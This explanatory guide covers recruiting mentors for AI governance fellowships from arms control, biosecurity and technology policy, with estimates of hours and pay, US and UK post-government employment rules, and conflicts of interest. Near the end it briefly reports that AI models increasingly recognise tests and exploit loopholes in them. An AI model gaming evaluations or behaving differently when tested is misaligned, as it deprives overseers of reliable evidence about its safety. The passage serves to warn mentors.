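# Recruiting AI governance mentors from arms control, biosecurity and technology policy

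## Why AI governance programs look to other fields for mentors

AI governance is the set of laws, institutions, agreements and company practices that steer how people build and use artificial intelligence, together with the research that informs them. The field is young, and most people with long careers in policymaking have worked on other subjects, such as nuclear weapons, dangerous pathogens or the internet. Programs that train newcomers to AI governance look to some of them for help. A newcomer here is anyone learning the work, such as a student, a fellow or an official changing careers. An outside mentor is someone who advises newcomers after gaining most of their experience in another policy field.

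### The work and its vocabulary

Much of the work in AI governance is writing. MATS's *Policy and Governance*, which describes one track of a ten-week research fellowship in Berkeley, lists policy memos, regulatory comments, technical specifications and comparisons of regulatory regimes among fellows' work. The readers of these documents work for regulators, standards bodies, AI companies and government AI institutes. Other people in the field lobby, organize workshops, write the internal rules of AI companies or review draft bills. In June 2026, Transformer's *How to fill Congress’s AI knowledge gap* reported that US state legislators had introduced 1,346 AI bills that year, across 48 states.

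Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. Rules for frontier AI often apply only above a threshold of training compute, the number of arithmetic operations used to train a model. Verification is how parties to an agreement check that the others are keeping it. For AI, that could mean checking what the chips in a data center have been used for. This is much broader than "formal verification", in which engineers prove that a program meets its specification. Knowledge or technology is dual use when it serves both beneficial and harmful ends. For example, a method for studying how a virus spreads may also help someone make it spread faster.

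### What a mentor does

Fellowships of about three months are a common way into AI governance. At the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, a think tank, fellows on the research track choose a question with their supervisor in the first weeks and are then responsible for the analysis and writing (*AI Policy Fellowship Spring 2027*). The supervisor comments on direction, methods and drafts. Fellows in GovAI's program have two weeks to explore before they commit to a proposal (*UK Winter Fellowship 2027, Research Track*). At ERA's fellowship in Cambridge, England, a mentor may also introduce the fellow to collaborators and advise on where and when to publish, while a separate research manager keeps the project on schedule (*Frequently Asked Questions*).

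ERA offers a one-hour weekly call, and one MATS mentor offers about the same, plus detailed comments on plans and drafts. Over ten weeks, that is about ten hours of conversation. This is too little time to teach a policy field, but a mentor can stop a fellow from spending six weeks on a memo that no office has the authority to act on. That mistake is obvious to anyone who has worked in such an office and very hard to see from outside.

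### A working day in the other fields

Arms control negotiators work closely with text. Linton Brooks was the last chief US negotiator of START, the 1991 treaty that limited American and Soviet long-range nuclear forces. In *How to Succeed at Arms Control Despite Tough Odds* (2021), he recalls that the treaty's central limits fit on a single page, while the implementing details, mostly about verification, run to several hundred. The English and Russian versions must mean the same thing, because each counts as the authentic treaty. In Washington, officials from the major agencies argue over the delegation's formal instructions, a process known as backstopping. After the treaty is signed, senators submit hundreds or perhaps thousands of written questions, and a single answer might decide a vote.

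Inspectors at the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) check that states use nuclear material as they have declared. They confirm that spent fuel is in cooling ponds by its blue glow, and they compare a plant's layout with the design that its government submitted. A full inventory of a large site can take up to ten inspectors one to two weeks.

Biosecurity is the effort to prevent pandemics and the misuse of biology. Its policy staff press governments to stockpile protective equipment or limit dangerous experiments, for example, according to 80,000 Hours' career guide *Pandemic prevention and biosecurity*. Biosafety officers assess the risks of experiments, inspect laboratories, train researchers and respond to accidents. Since a 2014 federal policy, officers in the United States have also had to identify and monitor dual-use research of concern, Tran notes in *Trends in Demographics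 Among Biosafety Professionals* (2025).

Technology policy covers privacy, cybersecurity, competition, telecommunications and now AI. The nonprofit TechCongress places technologists in congressional offices, and one of them, Lars Erik Schönander, joined the Senate Small Business Committee in 2024. In *Day in the Life of a TechCongress Fellow*, he recalls that policy research there mostly meant writing, reviewing and rewriting legislation. He also met constituents and ran data analyses that Congress lacks the staff to do. Crystal Grant, a geneticist who joined Senator Elizabeth Warren's oversight staff in 2020, worked on three bills that were never introduced. Her oversight work went better, and she learned that one letter from a member of Congress is sometimes enough to end an improper practice.

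These jobs have little subject matter in common, but they all depend on knowing how to do policy work, such as how to clear a memo through several agencies or when a letter will achieve more than a bill. People learn much of this craft knowledge only by doing the work.

### The evidence of a shortage

The most direct public evidence that AI governance lacks practical know-how comes from MATS Research, which runs the Berkeley fellowship. In the last quarter of 2025, John Teichman interviewed 23 hiring managers, research leads and funders across AI safety. For governance roles, they said the main skills gap was substantive policy knowledge combined with direct government experience. Many technically strong candidates did not know which agencies exist, how Congress differs from the executive branch or what regulatory tools are available. Newcomers can look those things up, but they also need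 to understand political timing, relationships across party lines and how to handle a bureaucracy. Teichman describes much of this knowledge as tacit and thinks reading alone cannot pass it on.

This evidence base is narrow. Teichman calls the work a synthesis of interview impressions, and most of the interviews concerned technical research, so the governance findings rest on a smaller number. The main finding, that organizations have too few senior people to supervise juniors, is about technical teams, and applying it to governance is an extrapolation. The interviewees wanted newcomers to work inside congressional offices, agencies and think tanks, which they rated far above policy projects that a fellow completes in isolation. A weekly call with a former official does not quite provide that experience. An outside mentor is therefore at best a partial substitute, probably most useful to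 people who cannot get a government placement because they lack the citizenship or the security clearance.

In *Talent Program Manager*, a job advertisement from autumn 2026, the research organization GovAI lists experienced people, including research supervisors and policy advisors, among the field's greatest needs. It adds that such people often lack both AI governance context and a clear route into the field. There is no comparable shortage of beginners. GovAI takes 60 to 70 fellows twice a year and accepts around 0.5% of applicants, which implies about 12,000 to 14,000 applications per cohort. However, the evidence for a shortage of experienced people comes from a job advertisement, and GovAI doesn't estimate how many more supervisors the field needs.

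*Talent Constraints in AI Safety* (2026) draws on every post and document its author could find from about three years of writing on hiring and training. It identifies roughly 15 to 20 fellowships that prepare people for governance and policy roles, and the author guesses that these produce fellows in the mid-hundreds each year. That looks plausible, since GovAI alone accounts for 120 to 140 and IAPS expects up to 45 in the spring of 2027. The author found "close to zero" public information about what governance organizations want to hire, and the fullest source dated from 2023. Some newer, unpublished data pointed to a need for experienced political operators and for people who combine technical understanding with policy knowledge.

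That agrees with what Teichman heard, but the agreement is weaker evidence than it seems. The author had been around AI safety for four months and acknowledges relying heavily on material from MATS, so the two accounts are far from independent. However, at least a few governance fellowships admitted fewer people than they had room for, which the author reads as a possible sign that too few applicants met the basic requirements. If so, extra mentors would not help those programs.

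Those who hire and train for AI governance say they are short of people with government experience, but nobody has published a count.

### Why the experience is elsewhere

AI governance programs look to other fields for mentors mostly because their own field is young. GovAI published its first research agenda in 2018, so someone who entered the field with that agenda has about eight years of experience. The first START treaty alone took nine years and six chief negotiators. In the 2024 survey that Tran analyzed, 43% of US biosafety professionals had more than 15 years of experience. Very few people in AI governance can have that much experience unless they gained some of it in another field. Yvette Bourcicot, a past IAPS fellow, arrived with more than two decades in national security and technology policy and had been a senior civilian official of the US Army. She was a newcomer by the definition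 above, but she could presumably have taught others about most aspects of how government works.

The field is also small for the number of people it is trying to train. *AI Safety Field Growth Analysis 2025* estimates that about 500 full-time equivalents work in non-technical AI safety, including governance, policy and advocacy. With several hundred new fellows a year, that is roughly one working professional per newcomer, and many of the professionals are fairly new themselves. By comparison, figures that are some years old show the IAEA hiring 15 to 25 inspectors a year into a corps of around 385, or at least 15 experienced inspectors for each recruit. Recruits had a mentor for their first year and usually made their first inspections under supervision. The comparison is rough, because fellows stay for three months and inspectors for years. Even so, AI governance cannot currently train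 its own people the way a field with the IAEA's ratio can.

People learn to negotiate a verified treaty by negotiating one, and nobody has yet spent nine years on a treaty about AI. Even an older field can lose the skill without practice. Brooks judged that the US government's ability to negotiate such an agreement had "completely atrophied" by the time talks on New START, a successor treaty, began in 2009. The people with this kind of practical knowledge are also getting older, at least in biosafety, where the share of US professionals aged 60 or over rose from 11% in 2013 to 21% in 2024. Retirement frees people to mentor, but programs cannot count on the same pool in ten years.

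### The case for growing supervisors instead

Some people in the field would mostly rather train their own. An AI governance grantmaker, whose views appear without a name in *Talent Constraints in AI Safety*, argued that it is usually a better bet to hire a young person and give them time to learn. The subject was the hiring of grantmakers, but the reasons carry over to mentors. Recruiters often have to choose between an inexperienced person who shares the field's aims and an experienced one from outside it, and the outsider does not always work out. Shared aims and personal initiative do not come with age. And experience of advocacy teaches less than people expect, the grantmaker said, because feedback on policy work arrives late and faint. Advocates themselves often disagree strongly about which of their actions did any good. (The grantmaker, as the review's author discloses, started in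 the job early in their career.)

The point about feedback should worry anyone who plans to ask a former official which AI policy would reduce risk the most. Three bills that die before introduction, as Grant's did, teach no obvious general lesson. The argument is much weaker against craft knowledge, because officials soon find out whether a memo clears or comes back with objections, and whether the other party's staff return their calls. Someone who has done this work for years has had a few hundred chances to correct mistakes, most of them within days.

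People in AI governance also have tacit knowledge that outsiders lack, such as who works on what, which questions already have decent answers and what current models can do. *Talent Constraints in AI Safety* says that much of what people who build up the field need to know cannot come from any other field or from a reading group. A mentor who chooses a fellow's research question needs much of the same knowledge.

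Both routes take time. A fellow who finishes in 2027 will have 15 years of experience in 2042. People can do useful work much sooner than that. The IAEA, for example, sends inspectors out alone after five or six months of training and a few supervised trips. Learning to supervise others takes longer, probably several years, some of them in government, and during that time the trainee takes up the time of the field's few senior people. Teichman found that a senior researcher on a technical team can mentor only so many juniors before quality falls, and this is very likely true in governance too. MATS tells prospective fellows that decisions in the next 6 to 12 months will shape AI oversight for years. If that is even roughly right, supervisors who are ready in the 2030s will miss many important decisions.

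Bringing in an experienced practitioner, meaning someone who has made or carried out policy, is quicker, but someone has to teach them about AI. GovAI runs an eight-week, part-time course for graduate students and for professionals from fields such as national security and law, which suggests roughly the minimum training needed. People in the field disagree about whether even a capable senior professional can reach a useful level in weeks without heavy one-to-one tutoring. The same overstretched specialists would have to provide that tutoring, and repeat some of it as the models change.

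Mentors from other fields seem worth recruiting for their craft knowledge, even if they have to learn about AI, because programs would otherwise wait years for that knowledge. They seem much less suited to choosing research questions, which people already in AI governance should probably continue to do. Either way, mentors need to learn the basics of AI before the fellowship starts, so that a former negotiator, for example, doesn't use up a fellow's ten hours of mentoring by learning them from the fellow.

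## Choosing a role for an outside mentor and recruiting for it

How much an outside mentor has to learn about AI depends on the role. A former official who comments on two drafts can let someone else check the technical claims, but one who is a fellow's only supervisor has to judge them. It makes sense to decide on the role before approaching anyone, because people have very different ideas of how much work a mentor does.

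### Six roles

The table gives rough estimates for one fellow in a ten-week program. The estimates for supervisors include about an hour of reading and written comments for each hour of conversation.

| Role | Mentor's time | Knowledge of AI needed |
|---|---|---|
| Primary supervisor | 20–40 hours | Enough to judge whether a question deserves ten weeks |
| Second supervisor | 5–10 hours | The basic terms |
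| Reviewer of drafts | 2–4 hours per paper | Very little, if someone else checks the technical claims |
| Career mentor | About an hour a month, often for longer than ten weeks | Enough to know which offices work on AI |
| Occasional speaker | 3–5 hours per talk, with preparation | None, for a talk on the speaker's own field |
| Senior fellow who mentors later | Up to three months, full time, before any mentoring | Strong interest at the start, the basics by the end |

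Primary supervisors have the hardest job. MATS tells fellows to expect at least an hour a week with their mentor, and some mentors give more. Matthew Gentzel, who makes grants on nuclear weapons policy at Longview Philanthropy, offers one to two hours of individual meetings a week, according to the MATS page *Matthew Gentzel*. His fellows can study, for example, how AI-assisted targeting should change nuclear strategy. He wants people who already know the basics of their topic and can run an open-ended project with little supervision.

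Gentzel, the nuclear specialist supervising this work on AI, has also worked on AI for a long time. He was a policy researcher with OpenAI and directed research and analysis at the US National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence. According to MATS's earlier description of his stream, roughly half of his grant budget went to nuclear risks connected with AI and other new technologies. Someone who spent a career on warhead limits and has only read about AI would need a lot of preparation to do the same job.

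Another option is to choose a fellow who can cover the gap. One biosecurity mentor at MATS offers half an hour every Monday and Thursday for strategic direction, drawing on experience of pandemic preparedness and US research policy. The fellow has to drive the technical work alone, and the mentor says, "I will not debug code." Applicants can see exactly what they would get, and more mentors should state their limits this plainly.

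Some programs screen mentors for research experience that most practitioners lack. SPAR, a part-time remote program, asks mentors for 2 to 10 hours a week and typically wants research experience equal to that of a late PhD student, though it also accepts people who have been through MATS. That test makes sense for someone who will supervise a machine learning paper, but a retired treaty negotiator would probably fail it despite knowing more about inspections than most PhD students. On an older mentor page, SPAR welcomed various levels of experience and adjusted how rigorous a project proposal had to be, which seems better for governance projects.

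Adding a second supervisor avoids most of these difficulties. In Anthropic's group of projects at MATS, each project has one primary mentor, who decides on key milestones and is the default person to ask for advice. Co-mentors come to project meetings as needed. A former official could co-mentor with a primary mentor who already works on AI governance. The fellow could then ask one about Congress and the other about chips, and would know that the primary mentor decides if they disagree.

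Reviewing drafts probably gives the most benefit per hour of a senior person's time. IAPS holds weekly work-in-progress sessions for its fellows, and a reviewer could join two of them without taking on anything else. A reviewer who reads the outline in week three can still redirect the fellow to a different agency or policy instrument, but by week nine they can fix little except the wording.

Career mentors talk much more about jobs than about research. Horizon, a nonprofit that helps people into US technology policy careers, matches each participant in its nine-month Career Accelerator with an experienced policy practitioner. Some of these mentors are fellows or alumni of Horizon's own placement program, so not all are veterans. Outside an initial training period, participants usually spend under two hours a week on the whole program, so they must spend well under that with their mentors.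 For a career mentor, knowing how a congressional office hires and how long a security clearance takes matters much more than knowing how a language model works.

Speakers give even less time. The University of California's Institute on Global Conflict and Cooperation (IGCC) runs a summer school on nuclear policy. In its July 2025 timetable (IGCC, 2025), Linton Brooks, the former START negotiator, had a 90-minute morning session on arms control and shared an afternoon session on modernizing nuclear weapons. The whole class heard him for up to three hours, and a small group dinner followed. An invitation like this lets a program that has never used outside mentors try one with little commitment. Staff can see whether the speaker answers fellows' questions or returns to old stories.

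In July 2026 the Frontier Security Institute in Washington named 14 fellows from defense, intelligence and technology to advise on its assessments, wargames and briefings for government. They include two former CIA analysts, a former Navy destroyer captain and a former Commerce Department adviser who led work on export controls for chips and AI. One of the 14 is still finishing a PhD. According to the institute's *The Team*, most fellows keep a main job elsewhere and use the affiliation for AI work that does not fit that job.

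None of that work involves mentoring newcomers. *CAIS Names Former xAI Leader Devin Kim President* (2026), from the institute's parent body, the Center for AI Safety, describes the institute as a "translation layer" between AI developers and national security agencies. Programs that want such people as mentors are therefore competing with organizations that offer them a title, publications and an audience in government. The programs have a fair chance of getting someone in such a post to review two drafts a year, but probably not to supervise for ten weeks.

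### Former officials often arrive as learners

If experienced officials are already entering AI governance, it matters whether they come to teach or to learn. IAPS's *2026 AI Policy Fellows* lists 28 fellows, 10 of them senior. Nine of the senior fellows have served in a government, a military, a legislature or an international organization, and the tenth is a professor of public administration. The nine include Yvette Bourcicot, the former US Army official; a retired Army officer who taught philosophy at West Point; a British diplomat who reported on national security trials in Hong Kong; and Gabriela Ramos, a former assistant director-general of UNESCO.

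Of the four mentors IAPS features for the same year, only Amanda El-Dakhakhni has a comparable background. She held legal and policy roles in the Senate, a US Attorney's office and the White House, then advised technology companies such as Uber. The other three built their careers mostly in AI policy and research. El-Dakhakhni is now a director at IAPS, so she too came to mentoring from within the field rather than directly from government.

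The count of nine outside learners to one outside mentor isn't decisive, because IAPS has many more fellows than featured mentors. Outsiders are nine of the 28 fellows (32%) and one of the four mentors (25%), which is hardly a difference with numbers this small. The four mentors are also a selection. The label "outsider" is loose too. Ramos led the work on UNESCO's global agreement on AI ethics, Bourcicot co-wrote the Defense Department's first governance framework for AI-enabled weapons, and another senior fellow works at the UK AI Security Institute. Several of these people could have mentored on some subjects from the first day.

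Other evidence also suggests, a little more strongly, that people with long public careers enter AI governance more often as learners than as mentors, although nobody has counted them across the field. Of ten biosecurity mentors with biographies on one MATS page, only one mentions a government or parliamentary job, as a staffer in the German parliament. The rest are mostly scientists, grantmakers and people who run organizations. Exceptions include Byron Cohen, who advised the White House's pandemic office and then DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, before joining the think tank RAND (MATS's *Byron Cohen* lists his fields as biosecurity, policy and testing AI systems). Several programs recruit experienced practitioners specifically to teach them about AI, including one from IST, a security think tank, for nuclear specialists with at least about seven to ten years of experience.

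This helps recruiters because someone has already paid for the training. IAPS gives a senior fellow $24,000 for three months. At least two of its 2026 senior fellows had already been through other AI programs. The British diplomat had finished a winter fellowship at GovAI, and Kristina Kempkey, who has more than 20 years of experience in national security and foreign policy, had done research at MATS. After two such programs, a person knows the vocabulary, has written something about AI and knows firsthand what fellows find hard. Asking last year's senior fellows to become this year's second supervisors is probably the easiest way to recruit, since it requires no search.

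GovAI may try a more deliberate route. Its advertisement for a talent program manager lists a senior visitor program as something the new hire might pilot in the first year, but gives no format or numbers. GovAI does set a useful standard for any such pilot, which is to run it cheaply, find out whether the route moves talent better than the alternatives, and then recommend expanding or stopping.

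In a cheap version, GovAI might bring in two visitors for four weeks. They could spend mornings learning about AI with GovAI's researchers and afternoons seeing fellows by appointment. With ten half-hour appointments a week, one visitor could hold 40 in that time, enough to see most of a cohort of 60 to 70 fellows once. Fellows would rate each appointment and record what they changed because of it. If almost nobody changed anything, GovAI could stop after spending very little.

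### How many hours a program needs

IAPS expects up to 45 fellows in spring 2027, each with a weekly mentor meeting for ten weeks. If a meeting lasts an hour:

45 fellows × 1 hour × 10 weeks = 450 mentor hours

Adding an hour of reading for every hour of conversation doubles this to 900 hours. If each mentor takes two fellows, IAPS needs 23 mentors, each giving about 40 hours. Longterm Wiki's *MATS Summer 2026 Program* records 120 fellows and 100 mentors, or 1.2 fellows per mentor. At that ratio, IAPS would need about 38 mentors. Former officials could not supply most of this mentoring even if they were willing, because few of them can supervise AI research on their own.

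Group sessions need far fewer hours. Suppose that IAPS put its 45 fellows into nine groups of five, and that each group met a mentor for 90 minutes a week:

9 groups × 1.5 hours × 10 weeks = 135 mentor hours

That is 30% of the time individual meetings would take, but each fellow gets only 18 minutes a week on their own work instead of 60. Reading five drafts also takes as long for one meeting as for five. A mentor could limit the reading time by asking each fellow for two pages, preferably the two that worry the fellow most.

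Whether the trade is worthwhile depends on what the mentor is teaching. Groups suit craft knowledge better than technical supervision. When a former official explains why a department's lawyers would block one fellow's memo, the other four can apply the lesson to their own memos, but correcting one fellow's estimate of chip production helps mainly that fellow.

A recent arms control fellowship at the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank, used the group format to pass on knowledge from senior arms controllers to the next generation (Cortino, *Negotiating Stability*, 2025). It split 20 fellows into five teams of four and gave each team a treaty and experts who knew it. Each team wrote a short paper from primary sources, then briefed the other fellows alongside a key figure from the negotiation. Relatively little has been written about the 2002 Moscow Treaty,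 which Cortino's team was given, so they interviewed people connected with the talks, many of them still active or semi-retired. Cortino found the interviews invaluable for context on the negotiations.

The veterans in that program only had to remember what happened and answer questions about it, not choose research questions or supervise anyone. The fellows did the rest of the work. An AI program could use the same format, and its mentors would need almost no preparation. For example, a team could reconstruct how one export control rule got through the agencies. However, Cortino's account is a participant's reflection, and the program has not shown that its fellows negotiate any better.

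For most fellowships, a mixture seems best. Each fellow meets weekly for an hour with a supervisor from AI governance, and former officials run a 90-minute clinic for each group every second week. For 45 fellows, the clinics add 67.5 hours to the 450 hours of supervision, or 15%. Three former officials could run all the clinics, each taking three groups for a total of 22.5 hours. A program can probably find three good people every spring, and it can be selective.

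### Writing the job and finding candidates

The search should start from a missing skill, so the role description should ask for "someone who has drafted inspection provisions and defended them to other agencies" rather than "someone senior from arms control." To find the skill, staff can go through the last cohort's papers and note mistakes that an experienced practitioner would have caught early. If most of the weak papers failed because the fellow misunderstood the technology, the program needs a better technical supervisor, and an outside mentor will not help.

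The description should also state what the mentor will not do. For a clinic, it might read: "You will read two pages from each of five fellows every second week and tell them what would happen to the proposal inside a US agency. You will not choose topics or check claims about AI." People with long careers get many vague requests for their time, but they can accept or refuse a request this specific in a minute.

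Candidates are easiest to find where former officials already teach, such as policy summer schools, whose speaker lists are public. The *Practitioner Mentors* list at the University of Virginia's National Security Policy Center includes Art Brown, a diplomat for 34 years who was US ambassador to Ecuador until 2025. People on such a list have already agreed to spend time with students, so the main remaining uncertainty is whether they will take an interest in AI.

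Cuts to the US government since 2025 have probably enlarged the supply of potential mentors, at least in some fields. In an April 2026 workshop summary, CGSR (2026), a security research center at Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory, reported that the United States had stood down various national biosecurity institutions, including the coordinating function at the White House. The government also closed USAID, its foreign aid agency, in 2025. Two of the ten IAPS senior fellows, Kempkey and Michelle Parker, had worked for USAID, although their biographies don't say why they left. This evidence is indirect, because nobody has published how many of the people who lost their posts want to work on AI or would be good at teaching it.

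People who recently lost a job have fresher knowledge of how agencies work than retirees do, although some of it describes offices that no longer exist. They are more likely to need an income, so they may prefer a paid senior fellowship to a few unpaid hours a week. They are also more likely to be inside the legal waiting periods described below.

Hesitant candidates may agree more easily if they can see the fellows first. For its fall 2025 round, SPAR let mentors apply without committing to run a project, then decide after reading mentees' applications. Mentors at IAPS also have the final say on whether to work with a particular fellow. SPAR's fall round did not require mentoring experience, and it offered guidance to new mentors.

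### Screening with a sample draft

Judging by the public record, programs test fellows much more carefully than mentors. GovAI gives fellowship applicants a paid remote work test, interviews them and checks their references. GovAI's *DC Winter Fellowship 2027* adds a 20-minute test of abstract reasoning. Staff can test a prospective mentor in a similar way by sending them a two-page AI policy memo and paying them for an hour to comment on it as they would for a fellow.

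The memo should contain some deliberate mistakes. For example:

- It asks an office to do something that the office has no authority to do.
- Its timetable misses the point at which the decision will be made.
- It describes what AI models can do in terms that were right two years ago.
- Its main conclusion depends on a loose comparison with nuclear inspections.

A former official should catch the problems of authority and timing, since that ability is the reason for hiring one. An outsider can't be expected to correct the outdated claim about AI, but a good candidate will mark it for checking. The comparison reveals the most about a candidate from arms control, because it flatters their own field. Candidates who don't question it may not question one in a fellow's paper either.

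The comments also have to be usable. A newcomer can act on "The committee's staff will ask who pays for the inspectors, so put that on page one," but not on "This needs more political realism," which is true of most first drafts. A past fellow can judge this better than a senior colleague and should read the comments without knowing who wrote them.

Twenty minutes of conversation can then show whether the candidate is curious about AI. These questions work without any technical background:

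- What have you used an AI model for recently, and what did it get wrong?
- What has happened in AI over the past year that you did not expect?
- Which lesson from your own field would you least like a newcomer to apply to AI?
- When did a junior technical colleague last change your mind?
- What would you want a fellow to teach you?

Curious people tend to answer with particulars, such as a contract clause that a model invented, while others talk about AI in general, often as it was when they last read about it. The question about a dangerous lesson is harder, and a long pause before the answer is a good sign. At least one governance mentor at MATS explicitly wants to learn from fellows, asking for people who are "able+willing to teach me things". An experienced official who finds that idea odd may still make a good speaker, but should probably not supervise fellows.

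These questions and the planted mistakes are suggestions based on what the job requires. No program has published a test of how well they predict good mentoring. Staff could begin to find out by keeping the scores and comparing them with fellows' ratings at the end of the program.

### Agreeing on hours and pay

The agreement should cover meetings, reading time, how quickly the mentor answers messages, and what happens if either side wants to stop. Reading time is the item people forget. A former official who agrees to "an hour a week" and then receives a 30-page draft will either skim it or feel cheated.

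Research programs often attract mentors by giving them help with their own research. SPAR describes this as what mentors get in return, and it also handles administration and helps with computing costs. Such help is valuable to a researcher who needs extra hands, but almost worthless to a retired negotiator with no research agenda. Covering expenses may not be enough to attract many people either. A 2025 mentor form from MARS, a research program that starts with a week in Cambridge, England, offered lodging and up to about $400 for travel.

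A senior IAPS fellow who works 40 hours a week for 12 weeks earns a stipend equivalent to $50 an hour. Experienced consultants charge several times that, so a program might pay mentors $150 an hour. At 20 hours per fellow, half of it reading, mentoring would cost $3,000 per fellow, or $135,000 for 45 fellows. The fellows' stipends would total at least $810,000, so paying mentors at this rate would add at most 17%, and paying only the three officials who run clinics would add far less.

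Some former officials will refuse payment, and a few may be unable to accept it, but it is still worth offering to everyone. A program that doesn't offer payment gets mentors who can afford to work for nothing, and has little standing to complain when they cancel.

### Legal limits on former US officials

US law generally allows former officials to mentor, though they often worry that it doesn't. The main statute, Section 207 of Title 18 of the US Code, restricts representing others before the government, and most mentoring doesn't involve contact with the government.

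A lifetime ban on what lawyers call switching sides prevents former executive branch employees from representing a private party on the same "particular matter" they worked on personally and substantially for the government (Congressional Research Service, 2012). The matter has to involve identified parties, so one company's application for an export license would count, while a general rule on export licenses usually would not. According to HUD's *Post Government Employment*, a similar ban lasts two years for matters that were merely pending under the person's responsibility during their last year in government.

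For AI policy, the cooling-off period for senior employees is more likely to matter. For one year, they may not contact their former department on behalf of anyone else with the intent to influence any matter, including general rules. "Senior" covers posts on the Executive Schedule, which sets pay for top officials, and people whose basic pay is at least 86.5% of that schedule's second level. NIH's *One-Year Cooling Off Period for Senior Employees* lists further categories.

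Federal regulations allow plenty of mentoring within these limits. A former employee may help another person behind the scenes if the help involves no communication to a government employee and no appearance before one, according to the text at CustomsMobile, last checked in February 2026. An appearance can be informal, and it counts even if the former official says nothing.

For example, a senior Commerce Department official might leave in June 2026 and then mentor a fellow on a comment about chip export rules. She can discuss the draft every week and mark up each page, but until June 2027 she should not sign the comment, call her old colleagues about it or sit in when the fellow meets them. Introductions are among the things fellows value most, but they need care too. An email asking a former colleague to hear the fellow's proposal could easily look like an attempt to influence the department,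 so she should ask her old agency's ethics office before sending it.

Negotiators face a stricter rule for one year after they leave government. According to OpenJurist's *18 USC 207*, it covers people who took a substantial part in an ongoing trade or treaty negotiation during their last year of service and had access to confidential information about it. They may not use that information even to aid or advise someone else on the negotiation, so private help can break the rule. This doesn't affect a veteran of START, but someone who left trade talks within the past year should not help with a fellow's paper on those talks.

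Further limits apply to some people who worked on government purchases worth more than $10 million, according to the Bureau of Reclamation's *Restrictions on Post-Government Employment*. These limits matter if the organization that would pay the mentor is also a government contractor. The Office of Government Ethics has a plain-language advisory on Section 207 that recruiters can send with the offer. Recruiters should take hard cases to the ethics officials at the mentor's former agency, because a written answer from them protects the mentor better than a program manager's reading of the statute.

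### Prepublication review

People who held US security clearances may also have to submit their writing to the government before they publish it. The duty comes from agreements they signed to see classified information, and for many former intelligence officers it lasts for life. In *Snepp v. United States* (1980), the Supreme Court let the government take a former CIA officer's earnings from a book he published without review, although the government did not claim that the book contained classified information.

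A review can take weeks or months, so if a former CIA analyst co-authors a fellow's paper, it may not come out before the fellowship ends. The CIA also expects its former officers to submit writing about intelligence before they show it to a co-author or a publisher, so even exchanging drafts may be a problem. The simplest solution is for the mentor to comment on the fellow's text and write none of it. Mentors are still not allowed to reveal secrets in conversation, and fellows should learn not to press them when they decline to answer.

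Some programs also run their own review. At MATS, one biosecurity company that takes fellows requires them to sign an agreement covering confidentiality and a pre-publication check for dual-use risks. A project can need both this review and the government's, because the first applies to the fellow and the second to the mentor. Staff should ask about both in the first week, while there is still time to choose a topic that avoids the delay.

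### The rules in the United Kingdom

British civil servants and ministers need advice or approval for many outside jobs under the Business Appointment Rules, usually for up to two years after they leave government. Unlike Section 207, the rules cover taking the job itself as well as contacting the government afterwards. Approval for the most senior officials normally comes with a two-year ban on lobbying government. A paid mentoring contract may therefore need clearance before it starts.

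The government abolished the Advisory Committee on Business Appointments in October 2025. The Civil Service Commission took over cases about the most senior civil servants, and the prime minister's Independent Adviser on Ministerial Standards took over those about former ministers. Departments deal with more junior staff, so a recruiter should ask the candidate's old department who decides. Advice written before October 2025 often names the old committee. Former officials remain subject to the Official Secrets Act 1989. Serving officials, like the IAPS senior fellow at the UK AI Security Institute, need their employer's agreement to outside work.

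### Conflicts of interest

A mentor can follow all of these rules and still have interests that bias their advice. The Frontier Security Institute notes that its fellows typically have main jobs at AI companies, defense contractors, universities and similar organizations. A mentor who consults for an AI company may sincerely believe that a licensing scheme is unworkable, but a fellow who hears this every week deserves to know about the consulting work. Disclosure is usually enough for a speaker or reviewer, but often not for a primary supervisor, who also influences which questions the fellow asks. When it isn't enough, the program should change either the topic or the supervisor.

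Gentzel's fellows can support grantmaking as part of their project, which gives them a rare chance to learn how funders decide. But fellows often need a grant when the program ends, and it is hard to argue with a mentor who might approve it. A program can reduce this pressure by giving every fellow a second person to consult and by asking grantmakers to recuse themselves if their fellow applies to them for money.

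Staff should ask for the disclosure in writing before they match anyone. It should cover current employers, clients, investments in AI companies, funding decisions and any plans to return to government. Those plans are easy to overlook, but a mentor who hopes for a post in the next administration may steer a fellow away from criticizing the people who would make the appointment, perhaps without noticing. Fellows should see the answers that bear on their own project, and the mentor should update them after taking on a new client during the project.

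## Teaching experienced practitioners about AI before they advise newcomers

Before former officials comment on fellows' drafts, someone has to teach these mentors enough about AI to avoid misleading the fellows. Ignorance alone does little harm, because a mentor can write "ask your supervisor whether this is right" beside a technical claim. Mentors do more harm when they strike out a correct claim because it sounds like science fiction, or approve a plan based on what models could do two years ago. Newcomers tend to believe people with 30 years of experience, so a confident mistake can waste weeks of their work.

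Many officials are behind on AI, according to their colleagues. *AI and the Future of National Security* (Tkeshelashvili, Verma and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 111 US national security practitioners and experts between April and July 2026. In their written answers, respondents agreed almost universally that their community underestimates the pace of AI progress. "We are fighting the war of 2023 still," one wrote. Many also thought that the government lacks the expertise to check what AI companies tell it.

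The survey isn't representative. The researchers invited 350 people through professional networks, and over 93% of those who answered had already worked on AI policy, risk or strategy. Respondents were therefore largely describing colleagues who know less than they do. A retired negotiator who has never worked on AI probably knows even less about it than those colleagues.

### What a mentor has to know

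A mentor needs a rough idea of how developers make a model, because many policy proposals depend on it. Developers feed huge amounts of text and other data through a neural network, a web of simple calculations, and an algorithm adjusts the strength of the connections whenever the output is wrong. Nobody writes out the rules that a language model follows. Further training then refines the model for particular uses. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026), in *International AI Safety Report 2026*, found that recent gains have come increasingly from this later training and from extra computing power at the time of use, rather than from larger models alone. If a fellow proposes a rule for models above a certain amount of training compute, a mentor who knows only that bigger models are better won't think to ask whether the later training counts toward that amount.

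Mentors also need to understand how AI models are tested. Developers and outside evaluators run models through benchmarks, which are fixed sets of questions or tasks, and also try to provoke dangerous behavior. Good results do not reliably predict how useful or risky a model will be in practice, a problem Bengio and colleagues call the evaluation gap. Models have also become more likely to distinguish tests from real use and to exploit loopholes in the tests. Passing a safety evaluation is therefore much weaker evidence of safety than someone used to inspecting equipment would expect. A mentor should ask who ran the test and whether the model could have recognized it.

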